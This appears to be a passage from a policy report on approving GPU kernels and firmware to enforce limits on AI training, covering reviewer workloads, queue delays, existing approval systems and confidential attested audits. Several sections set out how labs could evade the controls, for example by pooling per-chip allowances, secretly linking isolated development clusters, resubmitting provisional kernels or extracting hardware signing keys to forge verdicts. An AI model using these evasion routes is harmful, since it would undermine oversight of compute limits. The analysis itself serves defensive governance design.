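### What a reviewer could honestly sign

For firmware, a reviewer could sign a statement similar to the S.A.F.E. short report. It would list the team that did the review, the number of days they spent on the source code, the hash of the corresponding image, the attacks they considered, the flaws they found and the repairs they confirmed. If there is also a machine-checked proof, the reviewer could add that no input up to a certain size causes a memory error. The reviewer should not claim that the firmware is secure.

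For the matrix multiplication kernel, the reviewer could sign a statement that the code with this hash, launched with these sizes, writes only to its output, gives the same result as the reference in exact arithmetic, and performs about 1.1 × 10^12 operations per launch. The statement should name the tools and their versions so that, if a tool is later found to have a bug, the authority can find every approval that relied on it. If the tools checked PTX, the reviewer would also need evidence linking the PTX to the machine code, such as an attested build.

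The reviewer should not sign a statement that the kernel is "for inference" or "compliant". If the authority wanted such a statement, it would have to ask someone who could see the whole job and confirm that the chips ran it as declared.

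## How fast approvals could be issued, and what waiting costs research

Even a narrow statement about one kernel takes time to check, and AI agents are making kernels much quicker to write. Whether approval would slow research depends mostly on how much of the checking people have to do.

### How many reviewers an authority would need

Suppose developers submit 10,000 kernels a month and each needs 30 person-days of review, the time NCC Group spent testing Caliptra. That adds up to 300,000 person-days a month, or 15,000 reviewers working 20 days each. Most kernels are far smaller than Caliptra's firmware, so the real effort would be lower. But even at half a day per kernel, the authority would need 250 people who can read GPU code.

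It could review only new source families, or let software clear most submissions and send the rest to a person.

| What people review | Reviews a month | Days per review | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every submission | 10,000 | 30 | 15,000 |
| Every submission, briefly | 10,000 | 0.5 | 250 |
| New source families only | 100 | 30 | 150 |
| The 1 per cent that software cannot clear | 100 | 30 | 150 |
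| The same 1 per cent, briefly | 100 | 1 | 5 |

Reviewing source families works only if the authority can prove, for example with attested builds, that each compiled variant came from source it has reviewed. If only 1 per cent of cases go to a person, the software must be right about the other 99 per cent.

If Meta's agents submitted 8 million candidate kernels, as in the earlier example, reviewing even 1 per cent of them would mean 80,000 reviews. At one day per review, an authority would need 4,000 reviewers to finish within a month. It would have to exempt most of the candidates that agents try and discard.

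Reviewing firmware would take far fewer people. With 20 server designs in use, the first 500 images would take 15,000 person-days, or about 63 reviewers for a year. After that, there would be about 400 new images a year. IOActive's forecast for repeat reviews implies 3 to 7.5 person-days for each, which would occupy 5 to 13 people.

### Why queues grow suddenly

These figures assume that every reviewer is always busy, which would make the waits very long. Suppose one reviewer takes submissions in order, and both the arrivals and the length of each review vary at random. In the simplest standard model, the average wait before a review starts is

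wait = average review time × u ÷ (1 − u),

where u is the share of the time that the reviewer is busy. If a review takes a day on average, the wait is 1 day at 50 per cent, 4 days at 80 per cent, 9 days at 90 per cent and 99 days at 99 per cent. The wait grows this quickly because a reviewer cannot save the idle hours of a quiet week for a busy one.

Sharing one queue among many reviewers shortens waits a great deal. With ten reviewers, the same model gives a wait of about two-thirds of a day when they are busy 90 per cent of the time, and nearly 10 days at 99 per cent. To keep waits short, an authority would have to pay for some idle time, which is hard to defend in a budget.

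Rejections add to the load. If reviewers send back half of all submissions, the average kernel needs two reviews. A lone reviewer who would otherwise be busy 45 per cent of the time is then busy 90 per cent, and the wait rises from less than a day to nine days. Developers would also tend to submit at the same time, for example after a new compiler or chip came out. Even an automated service can slow down in a rush, as MacRumors reported of Apple's checks on Mac software in *Apple's Mac App Notarization Service Experiencing Slowness Following Release of macOS Catalina* (2019).

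### Three approval systems already in use

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security validate cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts and signs data for their governments. Volunteers review shim, the Linux start-up program, before Microsoft signs it. Apple scans Mac software that developers distribute outside its App Store, a process it calls notarization.

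| System | What the check covers | Volume | Typical wait | Backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST validation | A laboratory's test results and documents for a module | About 40 certificates a month | About 11 months | 181 modules in process |
| Shim review | Source, patches, build and key handling for one program | Probably a few hundred requests in all | About a month by one account, sometimes longer | Open requests on a public list |
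| Apple notarization | Automated scan for malware and signing errors | All Mac software that has to run by default without the App Store | Under five minutes | Normally none, though some uploads take hours or days |

NIST's programme is the slowest. A private laboratory tests the module, then government reviewers check the laboratory's evidence. Lawlor (2025), in slides for an OpenSSL conference, says a typical validation takes about a year, including two to four months of testing. In January 2026 the programme's manager, David Hawes, said the last 30 validations had averaged 348 days, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). Hawes also said the backlog had fallen from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months, and that the goal was "days".

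The volume in the table is an estimate from certificate numbers. NIST's *FIPS 140 Series Consolidated Validation Certificate* (2026) for January begins with number 5115, and Cisco received number 5324 on 10 June, according to sec-certs' *Cisco Go Cryptographic Module based on the Geomys Go Cryptographic Module*. That is about 40 certificates a month. Some, like Cisco's, are for one company's version of another's module and presumably need less new review, so the number of full reviews is probably lower.

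Much of the delay used to come before review began. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for a security component of Amazon's Nitro server card shows that it spent 329 of 377 days waiting for review to start. For an Intel network-card module, sec-certs shows 250 of 341 days. That queue has since become much shorter. On 26 November 2026, NIST's *Modules In Process List* showed only 13 modules waiting for review, about 70 under review, and about 70 in rounds of comments and corrections. For more than a third of the modules listed, the testing laboratory had to act next, so hiring more government reviewers would not have moved them forward.

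NIST shortened its validation queue partly by checking modules less thoroughly. Only 19 modules had completed validation under the current standard by February 2024, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*. That June, NIST's validation programme began issuing interim certificates, which are valid for two years instead of five. atsec says in *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* (2024) that these certificates offer less assurance because the reviews were less rigorous.

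Staff shortages have also limited the number of private testers. In March 2026, NIST's *NVLAP Lab Bulletin LB-163-2026* (2026) announced a pause in applications from new laboratories because the programme lacked the resources to assess them. An authority that handed firmware reviews to private firms could face the same problem, since someone would have to vet those firms.

The shim reviewers examine a much smaller program, but their *shim review* form requires the exact source, an explanation of every patch, build logs, instructions for reproducing the file, and an account of how the applicant protects its keys. Finding reviewers can be difficult. In October 2025 the contributors to iPXE, a program that starts computers over a network, were asked to find reviewers with no connection to their project. Stappers (2025), in *iPXE 16.1 shim (new submission)*, reported the next day that the reviews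 were done. But maxamillion, in *Please resolve the seemingly stalled secure boot shim issue*, complained of little progress on a request whose approval users needed before they could install CentOS Stream 10, a version of Linux, with Secure Boot on.

Linux developers avoid most of this delay because they need outside review only for shim. Each distribution puts its own certificate inside shim and then signs its later programs itself, which is called delegated signing. Matthew Garrett (mjg59, 2022) says in *A report from the 2022 Image-Based Linux Summit* that shim exists mainly so that distributions can update fast-changing parts themselves, since a month would be too long to hold back a new Linux kernel.

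Apple's notarization service is fast because no person looks at most submissions. In one developer talk, Apple committed to finishing 98 per cent of submissions within 15 minutes and said most took less than five. In another, it said that notarization "is not an app review".

The exceptions tend to be large or unfamiliar programs. A developer in the forum thread *Notarization taking 3.5–4.5 hours for large macOS apps* had an app of about 100 gigabytes. In *All notarization submissions stuck "In Progress"*, a developer reports waiting about 36 hours for the first submissions and about two minutes each for later versions of the same app. An Apple engineer says in *Notarization Submission Stuck "In Progress" for 24+ Hours* that the company occasionally holds an upload for in-depth analysis, and that delays become rarer as the system learns to recognise a developer's software.

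### Which system kernel approval would resemble

Kernel approval for memory safety could work like Apple's service. Honeycomb's analyser needs milliseconds per kernel, so computing time would not hold up approval. Firmware approval would be more like shim review or NIST validation, with people reading a small number of important programs.

Apple's speed would be harder to match for research code. Its system gets faster as it becomes familiar with a program, but a researcher's kernel may be unlike anything the authority has seen. A checker that held unfamiliar code for closer study would most often delay the most original work.

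Apple can also tolerate some mistakes, because it can block a malicious app later and protect most users. If an authority mistakenly approved code for a forbidden training run, the run could finish in hours. Quick checks can also let attackers obtain valid signatures, as happened with Windows drivers. To be both quick and strict, an authority would need a strong automated test, but nobody has one that can enforce limits on training by checking single kernels.

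### Twenty edits in one day

Suppose a researcher is trying to speed up an attention kernel on a Hopper chip. They change a few lines, compile the kernel, time a run, then repeat. They do this 20 times in an eight-hour day, or once every 24 minutes. Each edit depends on the previous result, so they cannot submit all 20 versions for approval together.

| Design | What needs approval | Who approves it | Wait for 20 edits |
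|---|---|---|---|
| Hash allowlist, human review | Each compiled file | The authority's reviewers | 20 working days, at one day per file |
| Hash allowlist, automated check | Each compiled file | The authority's software | 1 hour 40 minutes, at five minutes per file |
| Toolchain signing | The compiler and build recipe, in advance | The authority, after which a service signs each file | 14 minutes if a protected machine has to start each time, much less if it is already running |
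| Delegated signing | The laboratory, in advance | The authority, after which the laboratory signs each file | Seconds |
| Recording and later audit | The recorder and firmware, in advance | The authority, with no decision on each file | None |

One day per file is generous for human review. At NIST's average of 348 days, the 20 edits would take 19 years.

With toolchain signing, the researcher could still get stuck if an edit needed hand-written machine instructions. Under recording, some of the work would come later. If auditors sampled 1 per cent of versions at random, they would have an 18 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 20. The laboratory would then have to find the source and data for an experiment the researcher might have forgotten.

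Petrie and Aarne want false alarms to be rare and the controls not to impede development or debugging significantly, but they don't put numbers on either goal. They do offer guesses about cost, which are 1 to 2 per cent for typical conditions, 5 per cent for regulation, and 20 per cent with "high-level buy-in", meaning strong support from the people in charge.

If the same percentages applied to the researcher's day, 1 per cent would allow a wait of about 14 seconds per edit, 5 per cent 72 seconds, and 20 per cent almost 5 minutes. A fresh protected machine for each build would take 42 seconds, which is within the limit for regulation but over the one for typical conditions. A service as fast as Apple's would barely meet the most generous limit. These comparisons assume the researcher can do nothing useful while waiting, which is about right for short waits but too pessimistic for long ones.

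False alarms could delay research more than the routine checks do. Suppose the software wrongly stops 1 per cent of edits and a person needs a day to clear each one. A researcher making 20 edits a day would lose a fifth of a day for every day's work, which alone would use up the 20 per cent. To keep the loss to 1 per cent, the software could stop only one honest edit in 2,000. AI agents would lose less time to false alarms, because they can drop a blocked candidate and try another.

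An authority that takes months to approve one kernel can also keep a whole model off a new accelerator, even if it approves the others promptly. According to *KernelEvolve*, Meta's advertising models run more than 200 different operations to prepare data, and a new accelerator needs kernels for every operation a model uses. If one is missing, Meta may have to prepare the data on separate CPU servers. In one production model, this raised the 99th-percentile response time from 61 to 97 milliseconds, close to the limit of 100.

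### Exemptions for research, and how people could abuse them

The researcher probably wants to keep only one of the 20 versions. Apple's rules make a similar distinction. *Q&A with the Mac notary service team* (2024) asks developers to submit every version they might distribute, including test versions, but does not require them to submit an app that does not work yet. An authority could likewise leave most experiments alone and concentrate on code that runs at scale.

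**A small allowance for unapproved code.** Each chip could run unapproved kernels for a few minutes a day. Petrie and Aarne suggest something similar for data, letting small amounts enter a cluster without explanation as long as the system logs the total. But a laboratory could combine the allowances. If 100,000 H100s each had ten free minutes a day, together they could do about 2.4 × 10^22 operations daily and reach the proposed prohibition threshold of 10^24 in six weeks. The allowance should therefore be set for the whole laboratory, not for each chip, and unused time should not carry over.

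Researchers could run unapproved kernels on isolated development machines, each with a few chips and no fast link to the rest of the data centre. A group of eight H100s would be too slow for a large run, but a laboratory that secretly linked 100 such groups could reach 10^24 operations in about 36 days. Inspectors would therefore have to check the network and limit the number of groups. Tests on small machines would also miss faults that appear only in complete models, so researchers would still need a quick way to test at full size.

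**Provisional approval.** The authority could let a kernel run at once and cancel the approval unless a full review followed within, say, 30 days. NIST's interim certificates are a slower version of this. A laboratory planning a forbidden run would need only a few hours of provisional approval on enough chips. It could also make a trivial change every 30 days and resubmit the kernel as new. The authority could respond by limiting provisional kernels to a small number of chips and counting all versions from the same source as one.

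A developer who reported a serious security flaw could have the fix reviewed first. Developers would then have a reason to call every update a security fix, or to hide a new feature inside a real fix. Reviewers could restrict the fast route to small changes from an approved version and do a fuller review afterwards. They would also need spare capacity, because otherwise each urgent case would delay the other reviews.

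Isolated machines seem the best of these options for everyday research, because the physical limit on their computing power holds regardless of what the researcher says the code is for. The authority also needs a fast way to approve security fixes, whatever else it does.

### When a known flaw has to wait for approval

Slow approval can make machines less secure. Once a vendor has written a fix, attackers who get hold of it can compare it with the old version to find the flaw. Every machine that cannot yet load the fix is then an easier target.

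According to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, US agencies must treat encryption from an unvalidated module as no protection at all, and a product stays validated only while it uses the exact version that NIST validated. An agency that learns of a flaw may therefore have to choose between a validated module that attackers can break and a repaired one that counts as no protection until NIST validates it. Lawlor mentions a separate route for updating a validated module after someone finds a vulnerability, which should shorten the wait.

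An agency could break the rules in an emergency and install the repaired but unapproved module, but a guarantee processor would not load it because it accepts only approved code.

If a vendor fixes six serious flaws a year, and each fix waits 30 days for approval with no overlap between waits, its customers run code with a known, repairable flaw for 180 days a year. Two-day approvals would reduce that to 12 days. If an authority received the December 2025 firmware for NVIDIA's DGX B200 server and took 348 days to approve it, which is NIST's average, it would have finished around the end of November 2026. NVIDIA had released two newer versions by then.

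Queues can also delay improvements that governments are asking for. SafeLogic submitted a module with the new post-quantum signature algorithms on 19 May 2026 (Archer, 2026, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*). It was still in the comment stage on 26 November, a few days before the NSA called for a faster changeover.

One approval often depends on another. Geomys, which maintains a cryptographic module for the Go programming language, reported that NIST's separate check on sources of random numbers had once been quick but was taking up to three months. The company could not submit its module until that check was complete. Accelerator code would have similar dependencies. If a security fix needed a new compiler, the authority would have to approve the compiler before anyone could build the repaired kernels.

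Some delay is useful because a hurried fix can stop machines from working. Many operators test firmware for weeks before they install it, and the authority could do its review during those weeks. The review would add little to the wait if the vendor sent the fix to the authority as soon as it was written, but the vendor would have to trust the authority to keep the flaw secret.

### What a trial should measure

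A trial could begin without blocking anything. A few laboratories would record every new kernel they loaded, and the authority's software would log whether it would have approved each one. This would show how many new kernels researchers and agents produce each day, how many come from source code that reviewers already know, and how often the software would have blocked legitimate work. If it would have blocked fewer than one legitimate edit in 2,000, requiring approval in advance might be tolerable for research. If it would have blocked one in 100, laboratories would need broad exemptions or a system of later audits.

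The trial should report the wait for the slowest 1 per cent of submissions as well as the average, since a few long delays can hold up a project. It should also separate the time reviewers spend working from the time files spend in the queue, and count the hours developers spend answering questions. NIST's published stages make part of this possible, and they already show that much of the remaining delay comes after a review starts.

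In a later stage, the authority could turn on blocking for some randomly chosen research teams and leave it off for others. Comparing how many experiments the two groups completed would test Petrie and Aarne's guesses directly. Critics would have a weak case if the slowdown were 2 per cent, while a slowdown above 20 per cent would exceed even the most generous tolerance. The authority should also time several real security fixes from the vendor's release to installation.

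Fast approvals would not justify the system if it failed to stop forbidden workloads, so a separate team should try to get some through, including through the exemptions. The trial should also measure how much of each laboratory's computing ran under an exemption. If most of it did, short waiting times would provide little evidence about how approval affects research.

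## Whether code can be approved without being exposed

Laboratories might refuse to join a trial like this if they had to show their kernels to outsiders. Developers write fast kernels for particular models and chips, so a skilled reader can often work out details of both from the code.

### What a kernel gives away

Kernel code can be worth keeping secret because it makes models run faster. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, combined the calculations and data transfers of a mixture-of-experts model in one kernel, so chips keep calculating while data is in transit. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), this ran models 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong alternatives that kept the steps separate. DeepSeek published the code, but a company that sells access to its models might prefer to keep such code to itself.

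Kernels also reveal how models are designed. In January 2026, developers noticed the name "MODEL1" in an update to FlashMLA, DeepSeek's public library of attention kernels. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly prepares new flagship AI model ahead of Lunar New Year* (2026) lists clues that MODEL1 was a new design. Its code differed from the current model's in sparse processing, support for 8-bit numbers and the layout of the KV cache, where a model stores its record of the text so far. These findings fit DeepSeek's next flagship, V4, which has a cache that mixes 8-bit and 16-bit numbers and an attention method that reads only selected parts of the cache.

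The number formats in a kernel can point to the hardware it is meant for. Fortune's *China DeepSeek releases open source V3.1 model to rival OpenAI GPT-5* (2025) reports that DeepSeek had optimised a new format for Chinese chips that were about to come out. According to Jiang's *DeepSeek’s ‘UE8M0 FP8’ innovation seen as boost for China’s AI self-sufficiency*, the format was UE8M0, which can hold only powers of two, and DeepSeek did not name the chips' maker. DeepSeek chose to announce this, but anyone who had seen its kernels earlier could have found the format there.

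Compiler code can reveal a chip's features before its launch. A few days before AMD presented its MI400 accelerators, Chips and Cheese's *Scrying the AMD GFX1250 LLVM Tea Leaves* worked out many features of one of them from changes to LLVM's public code. For example, each group of threads could use up to 1,024 registers (small, fast storage slots), twice as many as on AMD's earlier accelerators. An authority would receive similar clues, because developers write kernels for new chips before they launch. NVIDIA's *CUDA Toolkit 13.4 Adds Windows on Arm Support* invites developers to start adapting programs to Rubin before it is generally available.

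### How the secrets could get out

Reviewers who read source code see the whole method. If a laboratory submits an attention kernel with a new rule for choosing which earlier words to skip, a reviewer who later joins a competitor will still know the rule. *Verification for International AI Governance*, the Oxford report, warns that algorithm code may be the most sensitive thing a developer has to declare. This leak occurs under a hash allowlist if reviewers ask for source, and under toolchain signing if the build machine's operator can look inside, but delegated signing avoids it.

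Withholding the source code does not keep the method secret, because a reviewer can disassemble the machine code into readable instructions. NVIDIA supplies a tool for this. The tool in *CuLifter* translated every kernel the researchers tried, including some from vendors' libraries, into a form that standard analysis tools can process. More than 90 per cent of the translated kernels they could test ran correctly. A reviewer can also read the number format from the names of matrix instructions. Any hash allowlist exposes the method to the authority if the authority computes the hashes itself, because it needs the compiled files. Later audits of recorded kernels also expose it.

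Published hashes let an outsider confirm a guess about a file's contents. If the authority published a list for each laboratory, a rival could hash FlashInfer's public files and look for matches. The matching files would show which head sizes and number formats the laboratory used. The rival could not identify a wholly private kernel this way, because it would have to guess every byte. Public signature logs cause the same leak under delegated signing.

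A record of launches reveals more than a list of kernels, because it also shows the order in which they ran. *InferNet* (2023) describes an attack that identified known models from kernel calls, memory events and system measurements. The attack could tell an image model from a language model and one version of an image model from another, and it made no mistakes even when it had only part of the record. Sending hashes of widely used kernels out of the machine as the kernels launch might allow a similar attack.

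The timing and number of submissions can reveal plans even if nobody outside can read the code. Phoronix's *AMD GFX9.4.4 CDNA Firmware Published, More GFX950 Changes Point To Being MI350* reported 77 proposed changes to LLVM for a chip code-named GFX950, which appeared to be AMD's coming MI350. An authority that published its queue, as NIST does for cryptographic modules, would make such counts easy. If a laboratory suddenly submitted 300 kernels for a new chip, rivals could guess that it was about to receive a large delivery of those chips. Hash lists and toolchain signing reveal this pattern to the authority, while delegated signing hides it unless every signature goes into a public log.

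### What each remedy hides

| Remedy | What the reviewer sees | Whom the owner must trust | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review under contract at the owner's site | Everything | The reviewers, and the courts that would enforce the contract | Anything a reviewer remembers |
| Short public report backed by a confidential one | Everything, while the public sees a hash and any remaining flaws | The reviewers, and whoever stores the full report | The existence and version of the product |
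| Salted hashes | Whatever the authority asks for before it lists the file | The authority, if it keeps copies | The number and timing of entries |
| Check in a trusted execution environment | Hashes and a verdict | The hardware's maker, the machine's host and the writers of the checking program | The verdict, and the timing of requests |

Contracts work best for firmware, and vendors already accept confidential reviews under the S.A.F.E. process that Kondziela and colleagues describe. An owner could also make reviewers work in its own building, on a computer with no network connection. A company can sue a reviewer who breaks the contract, but a state has no such remedy against a reviewer who works for a rival's intelligence service. The Oxford report therefore advises states to let people read algorithm code only sparingly.

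Salted hashes stop outsiders from testing guesses. A salt is a long random number that the developer joins to a file before hashing it. The authority publishes the combined hash, and the developer keeps the salt. When the kernel loads, the host machine sends the file and the salt to the guarantee processor, which hashes them together and checks whether the result is on the list. A rival with a copy of the right FlashInfer file would also have to guess the salt to confirm the match. A 32-byte salt has 2^256 possible values, far too many to try.

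Each file needs its own salt, or anyone who stole one salt could test guesses about the whole list. But two laboratories' entries for the same kernel would then look unrelated, so if someone found a flaw in that kernel, the authority could not find every copy from the public list. It would need a private record of the unsalted hashes, which would be a valuable target for spies.

Salts do not hide how many entries there are or when they appear. The authority could publish a new list at the same time each week and add random strings until the list reached a fixed length. These fake entries would be harmless, because nobody knows how to make a file that matches a random string.

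### A certificate that shows neither source nor binary

All of these remedies except the trusted execution environment give someone outside the laboratory access to the code. In *Attestable Audit*, a workshop paper from October 2026, Takuma Imamura proposes running both the build and the review in protected hardware. An attested build links the source to the compiled program, and a second program, the auditor, links the same source to the results of agreed checks.

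| Step | What happens | What the verifier learns |
|---|---|---|
| Build | The developer gives the builder its private source and settings. The builder compiles them, and the hardware signs a certificate | Hashes of the source, the settings and the compiled program |
| Audit | The developer gives the auditor the same source and settings. The auditor runs the checks, and the hardware signs a second certificate | The same source and settings hashes, which checks ran, and the verdict |
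| Deploy | The developer installs the program and sends the verifier both certificates | Nothing more |
| Measure | The machine running the program proves the program's hash | The hash of what is running |
| Check the tools | The verifier works out the correct hashes of the builder and auditor from their public releases, and compares them with the certificates | Whether the genuine tools did the work |
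| Join the evidence | The verifier confirms that both certificates have the same source and settings hashes, and that the program from the build is the one running | That the running program came from source with this verdict |

The developer can also give the auditor a private file, such as a mathematical proof that the program is safe, to help with a check. The verifier sees only the file's hash. One pair of certificates covers any number of copies of the program, and the machines that run those copies don't need protected hardware as long as they can prove what they are running. A guarantee processor could prove which kernels are running.

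Imamura has built a prototype of only part of this, without the attested build or the verifier's side. It takes a Python script, checks its syntax and scans it with Bandit, a tool that looks for common security mistakes. It runs in a protected area of an Intel processor, which signs the script's hash and the result. Imamura reports no timings, but argues that protected hardware should slow the checks only by a constant factor, because existing tools run in it almost unchanged. The nearest measurement is from Hugenroth and colleagues, who found a 14 per cent slowdown for builds.

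The certificates can be trusted only if nobody has extracted the hardware's signing key. The paper describes an attack called TEE.fail, which extracts such keys from current processors by reading the signals on their memory connections, using equipment that costs less than $1,000. A laboratory that audited its own code in its own building could therefore forge a clean verdict. Imamura recommends that a neutral party, perhaps a cloud company, host the machines. A host that AI laboratories consider neutral may be hard to find, since Google, for example, sells cloud computing and also competes with them.

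If the hardware's maker revokes a flawed version, every certificate from that version stops working. The developer then has to repeat the audits and builds, and replace any program whose new build is not byte-for-byte identical to the old one. For a laboratory with thousands of approved kernels, this would be much like the mass re-signing needed after a signature algorithm is broken.

### Trying it on a kernel

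Suppose a laboratory wants approval for a private attention kernel on an AMD chip, and the agreed property is that the kernel never writes outside its own memory. Honeycomb's analyser works on machine code, so the laboratory can skip the attested build and give the auditor the compiled kernel. The certificate contains the kernel's hash, the analyser's version and settings, and a verdict of "safe". A signing service checks the certificate and signs the hash. The guarantee processor later hashes the kernel as it loads and confirms that the signature matches.

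Approving code without exposing it would be harder for NVIDIA's chips. The newer checking tools analyse PTX, so the laboratory would need an attested build to link the PTX to the machine code. That build would include NVIDIA's closed-source assembler. Imamura's design accepts tools whose compiled files are public even if their source is not, so the authority could confirm which assembler ran, but it could not easily rule out a hidden flaw in it.

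The certificate could also leak secrets. Honeycomb's verdict holds only under certain launch conditions, such as the number of threads and the size of the output, which might reveal the layer sizes of an unreleased model. The laboratory could avoid this by sending the conditions to the guarantee processor in a separate file. The public certificate would contain only a salted hash of that file.

It is harder to certify privately that a kernel gives the right answers. If the authority supplies a reference program for standard attention, a "yes" reveals that the kernel computes standard attention. A laboratory with a new method could supply its own secret reference, but then a "yes" would show only that the kernel matches another program the laboratory wrote. Private audits would therefore work best for memory safety, which reveals little about a kernel's purpose. For the same reason, they could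 not show that a laboratory was obeying a limit on training.

### Who writes the audit program, and what its answers leak

The laboratory has to be able to read the audit program. Otherwise the authority could write one that hid pieces of the source code in its output, for example in the last digits of a score. The authority has to be able to read it too, or the laboratory could supply one that approved everything. An open project could write the program, and several states could sign its hash after their own experts had examined it. The Oxford report suggests paying rewards to outsiders who find flaws in verification tools.

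Publishing a checking program does not help cheats if the program correctly proves that code has a property, because only code with that property can pass. But if the program looks for signs of disguised training, a developer who knows the signs can avoid them. The Oxford report therefore proposes public software with some secret test material. It also says that the code's owner should be able to read and refuse any test, and acknowledges that this conflicts with keeping test material secret. It predicts a kind of negotiation over which tests to run, but says the outcome is unclear.

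Even honest answers can reveal a design when combined. A yes-or-no answer gives away at most one bit of information, but 20 well-chosen questions could pick out one design from about a million. An authority might ask whether a kernel uses 8-bit numbers, whether its head size is above 128 and whether it skips earlier words. Each question might have a plausible safety reason, but together the answers would describe the model's attention method. Refusals also reveal information. If a laboratory answered every question except the one about skipping words, the authority could more or less infer the answer.

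The authority could limit this leak by applying one fixed set of checks to every laboratory and releasing a single verdict on the whole set. Each laboratory would get the details privately so it could repair a kernel that failed. A fixed set would also address a problem Imamura points out: a developer can run many audits and show only the favourable ones, so the verifier has to specify in advance which it will accept.

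### When rival states do not trust the same hardware

China and the United States would each have little reason to trust a verdict signed by the other country's processor. The Oxford report says that confidential computing may not be strong enough for agreements between states, because a state with skilled hackers might find flaws in it. Inspectors also cannot examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

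One safeguard is to repeat each audit on hardware from several makers and accept the verdict only if all the results match. This makes the verdict harder to forge but the code easier to steal, because every machine has to process the code. Suppose there are three makers, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of having secretly compromised its hardware. Forging a verdict would require all three to be compromised, a 1 in 8,000 chance, but the code could be stolen if at least one were, a chance of about 14 per cent.

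The owner can reduce that second risk by keeping the machines in a sealed inspection room, with guards from both sides and one narrow connection that carries only the verdict. A compromised machine could then read the kernel but could not easily send it out. The Oxford report's jointly verified data centre, in neutral territory, would be a larger version of this idea. Data would arrive encrypted, and neither side could read the other's. Building one would be difficult because, according to the report, no civilian AI data centre is known to be able to withstand a serious attack by a capable state.

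Kernel audits have an advantage over checks on whole models because they can run on slow hardware. The report notes that states could jointly make simple devices using older manufacturing methods, which are easier to verify. These devices would be too slow to train a large model, but Honeycomb needs only about 30 milliseconds to check a kernel, so a processor 100 times slower would still finish in about three seconds.

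Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need for trusted hardware, because they can show that a program gave a certain result without revealing its input. Ron and Monperrus were mainly interested in proofs that are short and quick to check, and their experiments do not show that compilation can be both private and provable, because the verifier in their system has to see the source code to hash it. Imamura considers zero-knowledge proofs impractical for full builds, long series of tests or reviews by AI, because they need more resources as the amount of computation grows.

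Proving a run of a small checker might be feasible. If proving slowed Honeycomb's analyser by a factor of about 10,000, as in Ron and Monperrus's compiler tests, a 30-millisecond run would take about five minutes. This is a rough guess, because the analyser is a different kind of program from a compiler. That delay per kernel would be tolerable for finished code, but not for every experiment. The laboratory could make the proof on its own computers, and a rival state would need to trust only the mathematics and its own copy of the proof-checking software.

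### Secrecy against public scrutiny

Outsiders have often caught approval systems' mistakes. Google found Symantec's unauthorised certificate in a public log, and security companies found malicious, Microsoft-signed drivers because the drivers were in circulation. Private kernels do not circulate, and a public list of their salted hashes would be almost meaningless to anyone without the files. If the authority approved a harmful kernel by mistake or as a favour, outsiders might never notice.

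Delayed disclosure would restore some of this scrutiny. The Oxford report discusses a registry that would list each algorithm's hash, its owner and regulators' public judgments of it. After a few years, or once open-source methods had caught up, the owner would have to publish the algorithm, and the hash would prove that it was the one registered. For kernels, the laboratory would publish the file and its salt. The delay could be fairly short for many kernels, because their secrets do not last. For instance, the clues in DeepSeek's kernels lost most of their value once the company described V4.

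A promise to publish later is weak if nobody checks the entries in the meantime, since a false one could go unnoticed for years. The authority could pick a few entries at random each month and let reviewers from several countries examine them in an inspection room.

Under such a compromise, laboratories could no longer keep their old kernels secret permanently, choose which audits to show, or refuse a standard check without losing approval. The authority could no longer read code in ordinary cases or ask questions designed for one laboratory. The public could not examine a kernel while it was still valuable, but would get the audit program, the number of approvals and refusals, and eventually the code.

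States would probably not agree to publish military kernels, even after a delay. The Oxford report suggests that an agreement could begin by letting each state exempt a small number of sites or workloads from some checks, and tighten the limit over time. Rivals could still use the number and size of a state's exemptions to estimate how much of its computing was for military use.
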